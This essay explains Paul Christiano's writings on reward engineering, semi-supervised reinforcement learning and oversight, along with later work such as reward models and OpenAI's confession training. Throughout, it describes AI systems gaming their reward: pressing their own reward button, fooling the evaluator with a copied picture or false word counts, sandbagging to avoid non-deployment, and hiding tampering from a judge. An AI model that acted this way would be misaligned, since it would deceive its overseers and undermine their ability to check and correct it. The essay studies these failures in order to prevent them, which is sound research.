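# Paul Christiano's essays on reward engineering and semi-supervised reinforcement learning

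## Rewards in reinforcement learning and the cost of human feedback

In 2015 and 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote a series of online essays about practical problems in reinforcement learning, one of the main methods of training AI systems. A program trained this way attempts a task, receives a number that scores the attempt, and changes so as to score higher next time. For many tasks nobody can write a rule that computes the right score, and only a person who looks carefully can tell a good attempt from a bad one. The essays address how slow and expensive these judgements are, and the risk that a program will learn to get high scores without doing the task well.

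### Agents, episodes and the missing score

Suppose someone wants to train a robot to clean a kitchen. The robot's control program is the agent. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the camera image into the next movement of the arm. An episode is one complete attempt at cleaning, which ends when the robot stops or time runs out. The reward function is whatever assigns the episode a number, called the reward, at the end. Training involves running many episodes and shifting the policy towards the movements that preceded high rewards, so the robot learns to clean only if cleaning is rewarded.

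A video game keeps a score that a computer can read millions of times with almost no effort, but there is no such score for cleaning a kitchen. An engineer could count the dirty plates in view, but a robot trained on that count might well learn to hide the plates in a cupboard. The plate count is a proxy, an easily measured signal that usually but not always agrees with what the owner cares about. The ground truth is the verdict of an overseer, here a person who opens the cupboards and runs a finger along the worktop. Writing a useful letter or giving sound advice is even harder to measure with a simple formula. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out a research agenda that starts from the same problem and proposes learning the reward function from the user's feedback.

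Having the overseer score every episode would take too long, because training can require thousands of hours of experience. If the robot needs 2,000 hours in ten-minute episodes, the overseer has 12,000 episodes to score. Spending ten minutes inspecting each kitchen would take 2,000 hours, or about one working year, for a single training run. If a proper inspection takes an hour, the total rises to six working years. Engineers also usually train more than once, since they start again after changing the network or fixing a bug. If the overseer inspects only one episode in a thousand, the hour-long inspections take 12 hours per run. Reductions on that scale have proved possible, at least in games and simulated robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017) trained agents with human feedback on about 0.1% of their interactions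 with the environment.

Other parts of machine learning had long faced a milder version of this shortage. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, called a label. A photograph of a kitchen, for example, might be labelled "clean" or "dirty". Langford begins his lecture slides, *Active Learning*, by observing that web documents, speech samples and images are plentiful and cheap, while labels can be expensive. Semi-supervised learning can work with few labels because it also learns from unlabelled examples. Ten thousand unlabelled photographs show which kitchens look alike, so a label on one photograph is evidence about similar ones. Active learning needs fewer labels because the learner chooses which examples a person should label, typically those it is least certain about, and skips kitchens that are obviously dirty.

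Christiano wanted to use both methods in reinforcement learning, where the expensive label is the reward. This argument about cost predates May 2016, when he gave the name "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" to one version of the problem, in which an agent sees its reward on only some episodes.

### The essays and their dates

Christiano wrote the essays while he was a doctoral student in learning theory at the University of California, Berkeley. He had a $50,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on risks from technology, listed on its website as *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). He finished his doctorate in 2017 and went on to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

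Most of the essays first appeared on Medium, a blogging platform, under the heading "AI control", Christiano's phrase at the time for the problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators want. The index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* on Arbital, a wiki that carried copies, has 41 titles. The ones that matter most here are these:

- *Human in counterfactual loop*, probably the earliest, since Christiano already relies on its idea in *Efficient feedback*.
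- *Efficient feedback*, online by 24 January 2016.
- *Reward engineering*, also online by 24 January 2016.
- *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, May 2016.
- *The reward engineering problem*, 30 May 2016.
- *Thoughts on reward engineering*, which refers back to semi-supervised reinforcement learning and so came later than that proposal.

The January date is from the copy of *Reward engineering* that Schaefer (2016) put on Arbital. That copy links to *Efficient feedback*, so both essays must have been online by then, and they may be older.

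Many readers know the later essays from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, where the posting dates can be misleading. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a sequence of posts begun there on 29 October 2018, mixes new writing with old and includes both *The reward engineering problem* and *Thoughts on reward engineering*. *The reward engineering problem* was written a year before the 2017 experiments on human preferences but posted on the forum after them.

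### Why old labels go stale

Christiano begins *Efficient feedback* with image classification, where researchers label a set of photographs once and train any number of models on it. He then describes two situations in which researchers can't easily reuse data this way. The first is when they train a system to make decisions a person would rate highly, rather than to copy a person's decisions. If the range of possible outputs is large, ratings of one system's outputs are of little use for training another. The second is when a system acts in an environment, because different systems bring about different situations and need training data from those situations.

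Christiano's running example is a system that answers questions in ordinary language. The usual method would be to train it to reproduce answers written by people. He has three objections to this. First, training would treat any answer unlike the human one as worthless, however good it is, unless someone builds in a measure of similarity, which takes a lot of tinkering and only partly solves the problem. Second, the system has to answer as a human would, even when another way would be better. It cannot learn to use stiff, formulaic language when that is the clearest it can be, to say that it does not know something every human knows, or to outdo the human writers on questions that are easy for it. Third, once it holds whole conversations, it will encounter situations unlike its training data, because users will ask for clarifications that are rare between humans and describe its mistakes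 to it in unusual detail.

Feedback avoids all three. The system answers, a person scores the answer, and training pushes towards higher scores. But the scores apply to the answers this system gives at this stage of its training, so unlike image labels, they become less useful as the system improves. Early on, most answers may be barely grammatical, and the ratings help the system learn to write proper sentences. Some weeks later, when every answer is fluent, the old ratings give almost no information about which of two answers is true, and people have to start rating again.

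This account of why feedback costs more than labels is sound, though Christiano doesn't measure how much more. He cared about the expense partly because he thought that training methods with more human involvement were generally safer, and that making involvement cheaper would help them compete with methods that leave people out. The expense was also already holding up research. One of his examples is training a system to explain its own behaviour. A ready-made database of good explanations would be of little help, because the space of possible explanations is vast, the explanation needed may depend on the system doing the explaining, and machine explanations may look nothing like human ones. Somebody therefore has to judge the explanations the system actually produces.

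### Four ways to stretch a human judgement

The most influential remedy is to train a second model to evaluate the system's answers. People rate some of the answers, the second model learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward for the many answers that nobody has read. Christiano describes this method in one line of *Reward engineering*. The two models train together. As the system changes, people rate a sample of its new answers, and the evaluator is trained on those ratings too. Later work calls the evaluator a reward model, and it became central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

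If people rate one answer in a hundred, the amount of human feedback needed falls a hundredfold, but only if the evaluator is right about the other ninety-nine. Christiano called the approach straightforward in a sense but suspected that making it work well would be "both challenging and informative", and he did not go into the reasons. One reason is that the answering system trains towards whatever the evaluator rates highly, including anything it rates highly by mistake. Fresh human ratings correct these mistakes, and they are still useful a decade later. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports large savings in human data from an algorithm that updates the reward model and the language model as human choices come in.

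Christiano also asked what form the ratings should take. A person can score each answer, or can compare several answers and pick the best. Suppose an answer earns eight out of ten in the first week of training. By the tenth week the system has improved so much that the same answer deserves a three, because a rater who still gave it an eight would have little room to score better answers higher. An evaluator trained on both weeks' scores has contradictory data. The judgement that answer B is better than answer A holds in either week, so comparisons let standards rise with the system without the constant readjustment that scores need. However, a choice between two answers carries less information than two careful scores, so a project may need more comparisons, a drawback Christiano does not discuss. He left open which form would work best.

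The other two remedies are active learning, in which people spend their time on the cases the system will learn most from, and semi-supervised learning, in which the system also uses whatever labelled and unlabelled data is available. Christiano presents both as standard research topics. Researchers in these fields usually assume that labels of every kind are scarce, but he notes that a question-answering project may have plenty of ordinary labelled data, such as questions with human answers, and be short only of judgements on what its own current policy produces ("on-policy" feedback). Christiano thought this made the problem look more like reinforcement learning from somebody else's recorded experience than like classification with missing labels. He also wanted researchers to experiment with the kind of question they ask people, which most work on active learning treats as fixed.

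### Counterfactual oversight

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a system that predicts what its overseer would say about each decision and acts on that prediction. The overseer examines only a small, random fraction of cases, 0.001% in his example, possibly long after the event. Christiano called this counterfactual oversight because the system always does what it expects the overseer would have told it to do, if asked.

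Besides reducing the cost of human feedback, the arrangement lets one person oversee many machines and spend hours on a choice that a machine made in seconds. A group could also take the person's place. The overseer can object to things that no rule anticipated. Christiano's example is a trading system instructed to buy any asset whose price it expects to rise, which may buy one that is legally troublesome or that somebody is about to freeze. A system that predicted the overseer well enough would foresee the objection and not buy the asset. One that predicts poorly will make mistakes that a person at the controls would have caught, but it will make them because it misjudges what the overseer wants, not because it is pursuing some other goal.

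*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* compares the scheme with the usual practice of collecting labelled data, training a system and then releasing it into a world that may differ from the data. Under counterfactual oversight, the cases to label are chosen at random after the system has acted. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot treat checked cases differently from unchecked ones, so Christiano concludes that a system which behaves well on the checked cases must also behave well on the rest. He thought the full scheme, with its unpredictable choice of cases, would usually be overkill, but that it showed a fairly cheap and very robust solution exists, so the supply of labels need not rule out human supervision of very powerful systems.

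However, the guarantee covers only average performance, and Christiano knew that might not be enough. In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* he imagines a system that answers 100,000 questions a day, only one of which a person has time to answer. A day counts as a failure if even one of the system's answers is unacceptable. Suppose the system gets one question wrong every day. A random check has a one in 100,000 chance of finding the error, so the first detection takes 100,000 days on average, or about 274 years, and the system fails on every one of those days. If one answer in a hundred were wrong, the average wait would be only 100 days. Random checks are good at exposing common faults but nearly useless against very rare ones, which is tolerable when mistakes are small but alarming when one mistake can do great harm.

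Choosing questions well could greatly reduce the human feedback needed. Two explanations may both fit everything the system has seen so far and disagree on only a handful of questions. A human answer to any one of those questions is enough to rule out the wrong explanation. Those questions are hard to find when the predictor is opaque, meaning that its users see its predictions but not the competing explanations behind them. Christiano posed this as an open theoretical problem.

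## The 2016 proposal to learn from rewards shown on only some episodes

Christiano's essay *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning* (6 May 2016) turns the shortage of human judgements into a problem researchers can use to test algorithms. The agent sees its reward after only some episodes, which are called labelled. After the rest, it sees everything that happened except the reward. The goal is still to earn high reward on all episodes, so a kitchen robot that cleans well only when an inspection is coming has failed.

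The essay describes two versions of the problem. In one, each episode has a fixed chance of receiving a label, say one in ten. In the other, the agent chooses which episodes' rewards to see, and must keep both the number of requests and the total number of episodes low. Random labelling is useful because the labelled episodes are a fair sample of the rest, which counterfactual oversight also relied on. An agent that chooses its own labels may need far fewer of them, but its average score on the chosen episodes is a poor estimate of its usual performance.

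Christiano suggested scoring a learning algorithm by N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes the agent goes through and F is the number for which it sees the reward. A lower score is better. Suppose an ordinary algorithm learns a task after 2,000 labelled episodes. If every episode is labelled, the score is 2,000 + 2,000,000, or 2,002,000. If only a random tenth of episodes are labelled and the algorithm ignores the rest, it needs 20,000 episodes to collect its 2,000 labels, and the score rises slightly to 2,020,000. Now suppose that 50 labels are enough to train a reward model, and that the agent learns from the model's estimates over 10,000 episodes. The score falls to 10,000 + 50,000, or 60,000, about 3% of the original.

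The saving depends on how much a label costs. If a label cost the same as an episode, labelling everything would cost 4,000 and the reward model 10,050. With these invented numbers, the reward model is cheaper once a label costs more than about four episodes. An hour-long inspection of a kitchen that a robot cleaned in ten minutes exceeds that threshold on time alone, since it takes six times as long as the episode.

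### What an agent can learn without seeing its reward

The first algorithm Christiano suggests uses a reward model, as in his earlier essays. The agent trains on the rewards it sees and on the model's estimates for the other episodes. A month later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), including Christiano, took up the proposal in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as part of a list of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They credited his essay in a footnote. They thought a reward model should be feasible because many reinforcement learning methods already fit something similar, and they advised giving estimated rewards less weight than observed ones.

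The essay and the paper suggest much the same further methods. Two of them, semi-supervised learning and active learning, improve the reward model itself.

Another method uses the agent's estimates of how much reward to expect from each situation. According to the Bellman equation, the estimate for one situation should equal the reward received there plus the estimate for the next situation. The agent can learn which situations follow which from unlabelled episodes. If the robot knows from a few labels that a clear worktop usually leads to a good inspection, it can raise its estimate for every situation that it has seen lead to a clear worktop, including many that nobody scored.

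An agent can also learn a model of its environment and plan with it. A robot doesn't need a reward to find out that wet glasses slip or that a full bin overflows. This is probably the best reason to expect that a few labels could be enough. A kitchen robot mostly has to learn how kitchens and its own arm behave, and it needs the owner only to find out which results the owner wants.

Amodei and colleagues emphasized finding proxies for the reward and learning when to trust them. Their example is a cleaning robot whose real reward is a detailed human evaluation. The robot could learn that asking a person whether the room is clean predicts the evaluation well, and later that looking for visible dirt is even easier and nearly as good. For a first experiment, they proposed simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, with the reward shown on a random 10% of episodes, to test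 whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would with a reward on every episode. They expected it would, because the rewards in such tasks are simple, and suggested Atari video games as the next step.

### The reward button

Christiano also had a safety reason for wanting these algorithms. Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot presses a button when pleased with its work, and each press counts as reward. Ordinary training then favours anything that gets the button pressed. Cleaning is one way, but a capable robot may find it easier to press the button itself.

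In the semi-supervised version the owner's careful evaluation defines the reward, and the button is only a piece of evidence about it. The argument goes like this:

1. The evaluation defines a reward for every episode, although the owner carries it out on only a few.
2. When the owner does inspect, a robot that pressed its own button in a dirty kitchen gets a low reward.
3. When the owner does not inspect, the reward is whatever the same inspection would have produced, so pressing the button gains nothing there either.
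4. The owner's own presses usually agree with the careful evaluation, so they help the robot estimate its reward on episodes without labels.
5. A press by the robot carries no such information. By pressing the button, the robot loses evidence it could have used to clean better.

If the owner's presses agree with the careful verdict nine times out of ten, a hundred unlabelled episodes give the robot a hundred fairly reliable marks. But if the robot presses the button itself every time, the marks are all identical and give no information about how it did. Amodei and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a robot that hides a mess under the rug. Hiding the mess breaks the connection between the owner's reaction and the real reward, so a robot that uses the reaction as evidence should avoid it. They hoped agents would even have a reason to be open about their work, because openness would bring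 more useful feedback.

The argument fails if the robot can fool the owner who evaluates it. An owner who judges from a video will give high marks to a robot that points the camera at the one clean corner, and training will reinforce moving the camera just as it reinforced pressing the button. Semi-supervised learning lets the owner evaluate more carefully, because only some episodes need evaluating. This should make the owner harder to fool, but someone still has to design the evaluation.

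The claim about lost information also has a gap. Reinforcement learning commonly trains a policy to earn reward within a single episode, but an honest press from the owner mostly helps in later episodes, after training has changed the policy. Such a policy has no incentive to preserve the information from the button unless it can use the owner's response before the episode ends, for instance by going back to wipe the table. The policy would still gain nothing by pressing the button itself, but it might do so for no particular reason and spoil the data.

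Even when nobody can fool the evaluation, the learner may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose that in all 50 labelled episodes the owner pressed the button exactly when the kitchen was clean. The labels fit "reward comes from a clean kitchen" and "reward comes from a pressed button" equally well. If the reward model learns the second rule, training on its estimates will teach the robot to press the button. Labelling an episode in which the robot pressed its own button would correct the mistake. But if the robot does this in 1% of episodes and the owner inspects one episode in a thousand, the first such label takes 100,000 episodes on average. Once the robot presses the button in every episode, the average wait drops to 1,000 episodes, but by then training has thoroughly established the habit. Active learning could bring the correction much sooner, provided the reward model flags the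 robot's first press as uncertain.

Christiano proposed testing semi-supervised reinforcement learning in a video game that shows the score on the screen. The agent sees its true reward on a few episodes and can learn to read the display on the others. The experimenter then gives it an action that changes the displayed number but not the true score. An agent whose reward was the displayed number would use the action constantly. A good semi-supervised learner should discover that the display no longer shows the true score after the action, and so not use it. Amodei and colleagues add a variant in which the agent has to pause the game to see its score, so that getting evidence takes some effort.

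### The first algorithm

Finn, Yu and colleagues published the first practical algorithm before the end of 2016, in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They cite both the essay and *Concrete Problems*, but they changed the definition so that whole environments either have labels or lack them. An agent can practise without limit in a few labelled environments, where it always sees its reward, and then has to succeed in a larger set of unlabelled ones, where it never sees it. One of their examples is a car that learns on closed courses and then continues to learn on city streets.

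This version suits robotics, since a laboratory can have sensors that a customer's home does not. It is harder than Christiano's version in one respect, because the labelled cases are no longer a fair sample. The formal definition draws both sets of environments from the same distribution, but in the experiments the unlabelled ones were generally more varied or more difficult. The reward-button argument also no longer works here, because nobody ever inspects an episode in an unlabelled environment. If the agent's estimate of the reward goes wrong there, no label will correct it.

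The algorithm, semi-supervised skill generalisation (S3G), starts with ordinary reinforcement learning in the labelled environments, plus a bonus for varied behaviour. With that bonus, the best policy produces each run with a probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the run's total reward. A run that earns one unit more is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. Finn and colleagues then record runs of the trained policy and use this relation to look for a reward function that would make those runs likely. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The behaviour usually comes from a human expert, but in S3G it comes from the agent's own earlier successes.

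To fit the new reward function, the algorithm maximises the estimated reward of the recorded runs minus log Z, where Z is the sum of exp(estimated reward) over all possible runs. Without the second term, the algorithm could give every run a high reward. Nobody can list all possible runs, so the algorithm estimates Z from a sample, giving more weight to runs that were unlikely to be sampled. The sample includes runs of a second policy in the unlabelled environments. The algorithm alternates between training this policy on the estimated reward and using its new runs to improve the estimate, so the unlabelled experience improves both the policy and the reward function.

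Finn and colleagues compared S3G with a policy trained only in the labelled environments and with reward regression, which fits a reward model to the labels and then trains on its estimates in the unlabelled environments. They also trained an "oracle" policy with the true reward in every environment. All the tasks were simulated, and the policies were tested across a range of conditions, including the labelled and unlabelled ones. The table gives success rates for three of the four tasks, averaged over three training runs.

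| Task | Labelled setting | Unlabelled setting | Labelled only | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point around an obstacle | Obstacle height 0.2 | Height 0.5 | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reach a target with a two-part arm | Arm mass up to 70 | Mass up to 7,000 | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Make a cheetah-like robot jump a wall | Wall of 0.2 m | Wall of 0.5 m | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

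In the fourth task, the arm had to find its target from a camera image. S3G succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 69% for the policy trained only with labels and 100% for the oracle. Unlabelled practice therefore helped in every task.

The results for reward regression are less encouraging, which matters because it is the simplest form of Christiano's first suggestion. In the obstacle and arm tasks, agents that practised in the unlabelled environments using a fitted reward model's estimates did worse than agents that didn't practise there at all. This is probably because the model was fitted in one set of conditions and gave wrong estimates in another. Labelling episodes at random would reduce that danger, since the labels would cover some of the harder cases.

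The oracle scored only 36% on the obstacle task, far below S3G, even though it had the true reward. Finn and colleagues explain that the true reward is not always the easiest to learn from, and that the learned reward guided the policy better along the way. If so, part of S3G's advantage on that task comes from easier training rather than from learning the goal more accurately. Three training runs per task are also too few to conclude much from the smaller differences.

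The experiments also did not test whether an agent can manage with fewer labels. In the arm task without a camera, S3G used the same 200 labelled runs as ordinary training and added 900 unlabelled ones. This raised success from 75% to 98% while increasing Christiano's combined measure of labels and runs only from 200,200 to 201,100, but it did not reduce the number of labels. The 2017 experiments on human preferences came closer to Christiano's question.

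### Too little information, or too much expense

Christiano continued to rely on the idea in *Thoughts on reward engineering*, where he hoped that semi-supervised reinforcement learning would make it possible to train on rewards that take many times more computation than the agent itself. The researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay in *Alignment Newsletter #43* (2019), doubted that this would work even in principle. He worried that "there actually isn't enough information in just a few evaluations" to identify the true reward, and that something else would be needed.

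How serious Shah's objection is depends on what the learner already knows. Fifty yes-or-no labels contain at most 50 bits of information. That is enough to choose among a thousand candidate rewards, which takes about ten bits, but far too little to learn what a clean kitchen is from raw camera images. Unlabelled episodes can supply much of the missing knowledge about kitchens, but they cannot show whether the owner would mind losing a chipped cup that belonged to her grandmother. If a situation like that comes up in one episode out of 500, 50 randomly chosen labelled episodes have only about a 10% chance of including it. Active learning would help if the robot had some evidence that the cup might matter. The objection therefore seems right for rare and peculiar preferences, and much weaker for the ordinary parts of a task.

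In a separate exchange on the Alignment Forum, a commenter asked whether training with an overseer that needs a lot of computation could compete with standard reinforcement learning, where the reward function usually needs little. The commenter argued that when each reward takes more computation, an agent can try fewer actions, and that it may also have to devote much of its capacity to modelling a complicated overseer. The question was pressing for Christiano because in ALBA, his 2016 plan for training a series of increasingly capable agents, the overseer of each new agent is a person assisted by many copies of the previous one. Each evaluation by such an overseer takes far more computation than the action being evaluated.

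Christiano replied that the expense is acceptable only if evaluations are rare enough. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the agent, it should evaluate less than a tenth of what the agent does. At a tenth, evaluation costs as much as running the agent, so the total doubles. Christiano's goal for his wider training scheme was an overhead of about 10%, which with such an overseer would mean evaluating no more than one episode in a hundred. He called it a big open question whether that was possible, though he thought even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning.

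The invented example from earlier shows how demanding the goal is. The reward model cut the cost from 2,002,000 to 60,000, but a rival with a free automatic reward would pay only for its 2,000 episodes. Semi-supervised learning can cost far less than labelling everything and still cost thirty times as much as training on a proxy. It makes commercial sense where the proxy is bad enough that customers notice, but many of the cases that worry safety researchers are ones where customers don't notice.

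In later theoretical work, the agent itself decides whether to observe a reward. Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier, in *Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost* (2020), study an agent that incurs a penalty each time it observes its reward. They find that calculating the long-term value of an observation is intractable even in very simple problems, so the agent has to use rules of thumb. Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), allow for rewards that the agent can never observe. Their algorithm learns the policy with the best guaranteed result, which in practice means assuming the worst about any reward it cannot observe.

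## How to turn a judge's opinion into a reward

A few careful inspections help only if the inspector's judgment is worth learning from. In *The reward engineering problem*, Christiano mostly sets aside how much effort judging takes and asks how to turn even an excellent judge's opinion into a reward. He took the name from the researcher Daniel Dewey, who argued in 2014 that designing rewards becomes harder and more important as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous.

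The problem involves an agent in training, A, and a judge, H, who is smarter than A and makes good decisions. In each episode, A produces a transcript of what happened, and an evaluation turns the transcript into a reward between 0 and 1. The designers must build the evaluation so that A earns the most reward by making good decisions. They may consult H as often as they like and use any other tools they have. Christiano accepted that the full evaluation might take too many resources to run on every episode, and relied on semi-supervised reinforcement learning to make it practical.

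H could rate A's behaviour, or demonstrate the task for A to imitate. A program could also infer H's goal from the demonstrations. Christiano finds serious difficulties with all three approaches.

### The copied picture

In direct supervision, H reads the transcript and estimates how good it is, or compares two transcripts. If A is asked to draw an original picture and instead makes a few changes to an existing one, even a very clever H may not notice. A needs only one existing picture to make the copy, but H would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying.

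Direct supervision works if H is better informed than A about what is good. Let g be the true quality of an action, and let H's rating be H's best estimate of g. If H knows everything A knows, then A's best guess at the rating is also A's best guess at g:

E[ E[g | what H knows] | what A knows ] = E[g | what A knows]

A then gets the most reward by choosing the action it believes is best. The equation can fail when A knows something H doesn't. This can happen even if H is smarter, because A has special access to the computation that produced its own action.

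For example, suppose A's own original pictures are worth 0.5. A skilful copy would be worth 0.9 if it were original, but as a copy it is worth 0.1. If H thinks one in five pictures this good is a copy, H rates each at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. A therefore gets a higher reward by copying, and training reinforces copying. H could become more suspicious, but the rating falls to 0.5 only when H believes that half of such pictures are copies, and then H also gives 0.5 to an original worth 0.9.

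Christiano's remedy is to let H see how A chose its action. This is easy if A looked up the picture through an attention mechanism, the part of a network that selects which inputs to use, because the designers can tell H what A looked at. It is much harder if A memorised the picture during training, leaving a trace only in the network's weights. Then A might have to explain itself, for example by pointing out how its drawing resembles the images it trained on. Christiano hoped that explanations would also protect H against actions that exploit H's biases, since a judge who knows how a trick works can usually resist it.

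Christiano later called the general problem informed oversight. Because original art may seem a minor concern, he also used the example of an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer can see every bit the agent sends and still not know whether a harmless-looking sequence of bits will cause a disaster.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action it didn't understand. One reply was that some actions reliably work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that isn't allowed to use them will be less capable. The rule is also hard to apply, because every action has some consequences that nobody understands. Accepting an action because it seems to have worked brings back the original problem, since the agent may know why the result is worse than it looks.

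### Learning from what the judge does

Imitation learning avoids ratings by having H perform the task many times and training A to produce similar transcripts. One way to do this is to train a second network, a discriminator, to tell A's transcripts from H's, and to reward A when the discriminator classifies A's transcript as H's.

This goes wrong when A is less able than H. In Christiano's example, H builds a tower of blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. When A works that fast, its tower always falls. A would do better to stack the blocks slowly, but H never does that, so the discriminator can immediately tell that a slowly built tower is A's. A tower that is built quickly and collapses resembles 1% of H's attempts. If A and H each supply half the transcripts and A always works fast, about one collapse in a hundred is H's. A perfect discriminator would therefore give A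 a tiny reward for building quickly and letting the tower fall, and none for building it slowly.

H could demonstrate a slower method, but finding one that suits A may be harder than doing the task, because H has to understand A's limitations. Christiano proposed a procedure called "meeting halfway", in which the discriminator's output also helps H behave more like A. He wasn't at all sure it could work.

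Imitation doesn't solve the problem of the copied picture either. A copy is as hard for the discriminator to recognise as it is for H. The designers can't help by giving the discriminator access to A's internal workings, because it has to judge the picture without information about who made it, and a record of A's computation would reveal that.

Inverse reinforcement learning would infer a reward function from H's demonstrations and then train A on it. But if H always builds a perfect tower quickly, the demonstrations don't show how much quality A should give up for speed, or whether a short, stable tower is better than a tall, shaky one. H could answer questions about this, but the program would then need a model of how H's statements relate to H's goals, which is much more complicated than fitting a reward to H's movements.

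Christiano considered another difficulty more serious. If the inferred reward function is a network that maps a transcript to a number, it is a direct supervisor, and A can deceive it with a copied picture just as A can deceive H. The reward function could instead score possible states of the world, each of which specifies whether the picture is a copy, and A would use its own knowledge to apply it. But this works only for agents that plan with an explicit model of the world, and Christiano didn't know whether the most effective agents would be built that way.

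He concluded that direct supervision, with A supplying the information that H lacks, is more promising unless somebody solves that difficulty, though he still recommended research on imitation. Shah reached a similar view in his newsletter and called the gap in information the strongest argument he knew for making AI systems transparent. I think direct supervision is the more promising option in the example of the copied picture, because only it lets the judge look inside A.

 

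### Rewarding an honest explanation

Asking A to explain itself gives it conflicting aims. In the invented example, a copied picture gets 0.74 if A says nothing and 0.1 if A admits to copying, so training favours silence if H's rating is the only reward. Adding a bonus for helpful explanations doesn't fix this, because H can't distinguish a false "I copied nothing" from a true one and may give the bonus for both. Christiano wrote that training A to do both tasks "requires a new approach".

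OpenAI tried one such approach nine years later. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated on a test.

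OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the model must have failed to confess a higher share of its violations. If it had broken its instructions 40% of the time, for instance, it would have concealed or missed 11% of its violations.

The confession judge can make mistakes too, so the model might learn to deceive it as well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect honest confessions to get more reward. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick gets more reward on average. When the model has to confess, falsely denying the trick might also fool the judge half the time. But the model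 can show exactly how the trick worked, and if the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, admitting the trick gets more reward than denying it.

An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write texts whose sentences had set word counts, such as alternating between 12 and 18, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting these failures in the main answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

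Barak and colleagues found that the model was generally more likely after training to say that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction, but it seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the threshold. An explanation that omits the motive is of limited use to a judge who needs to know how the model chose its action.

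Confession training removes the conflict by keeping the explanation from affecting the action's score, but Christiano wanted H to use the explanation when scoring the action. A model trained with confessions could copy a picture, earn a reward for admitting it, and keep the picture's score of 0.74. If the developers lowered that score after an admission, the model would again have a reason to hide the copying. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour rather than prevent it. They may still indirectly help prevent it, because developers who learn how a model cheats can fix the task it cheated on.

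Hidden flaws are a harder test of confessions than miscounted words. One commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues expected that models would do things humans can't easily notice, and then report only what a human would have seen. Another supposed that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing subtle tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it and marking it as wrong. The model would then earn more reward by staying silent about the tampering and confessing a trivial fault. Honesty would earn more only if the penalty for concealment were more than 50 times the loss from a misunderstood confession. One of the post's authors replied that the team was working on a heavy penalty for concealment and on giving the judge more computing power than the model. The copied picture is a hidden flaw of this kind, so confessions have so far worked best on cases easier than the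 one Christiano had in mind.

### Noisy judgements and complicated rewards

*Thoughts on reward engineering* discusses problems that Christiano considered relatively straightforward. For simplicity, he considers an agent that takes a single action, a, and an overseer who must give it a reward, R(a).

Four of his six problems have fairly short answers:

- **Long time horizons:** nobody can train an agent on 40-year episodes, so the overseer has to predict long-term consequences and include them in the reward.
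- **Uncertainty about what the overseer values:** the overseer can measure every action against a fixed yardstick, such as a dollar in the user's bank account, provided the yardstick's own value is fairly stable.
- **Widely varying stakes:** if decisions range in importance from one cent to $10,000, training can include the important ones more often and scale down their rewards to match.
- **Sparse rewards:** if almost everything the agent tries is worthless, as random text is when the task is to write an email, it needs hints such as partial credit or demonstrations.

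Christiano illustrates the problem of noise with a cup of coffee. To judge whether drinking it is good for Alice, an overseer estimates how happy Alice will be in a year with and without the coffee, then subtracts one estimate from the other. Suppose each estimate has a typical error of 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the coffee adds 0.1 points. If the errors are independent, the difference has a typical error of about 14 points, and the overseer would have to average 20,000 such pairs to bring the error down to the size of the effect.

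A direct comparison can be much more accurate, because the overseer can ignore everything about Alice's year that the coffee doesn't change. If a comparison is typically off by 0.2 points, four comparisons are enough. Christiano therefore replaces R(a) with a function C(a, a′), which measures how much better a is than a′. C is antisymmetric, meaning that C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a), so if C(coffee, tea) is 2, C(tea, coffee) is −2.

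Comparisons don't directly give each action a reward, so Christiano turns training into a game between two agents. They propose actions a and a′ and receive rewards C(a, a′) and C(a′, a), which sum to zero. At equilibrium, neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, so neither chooses an action that is clearly worse than another it could think of.

This holds even when the overseer's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose she prefers plan X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by the same amount, and prefers all three to plan W. No ordinary reward function can represent these circular preferences. In the game, as in rock, paper, scissors, each agent picks X, Y and Z a third of the time. The agents never pick W, though they give the overseer no help in choosing among the other three.

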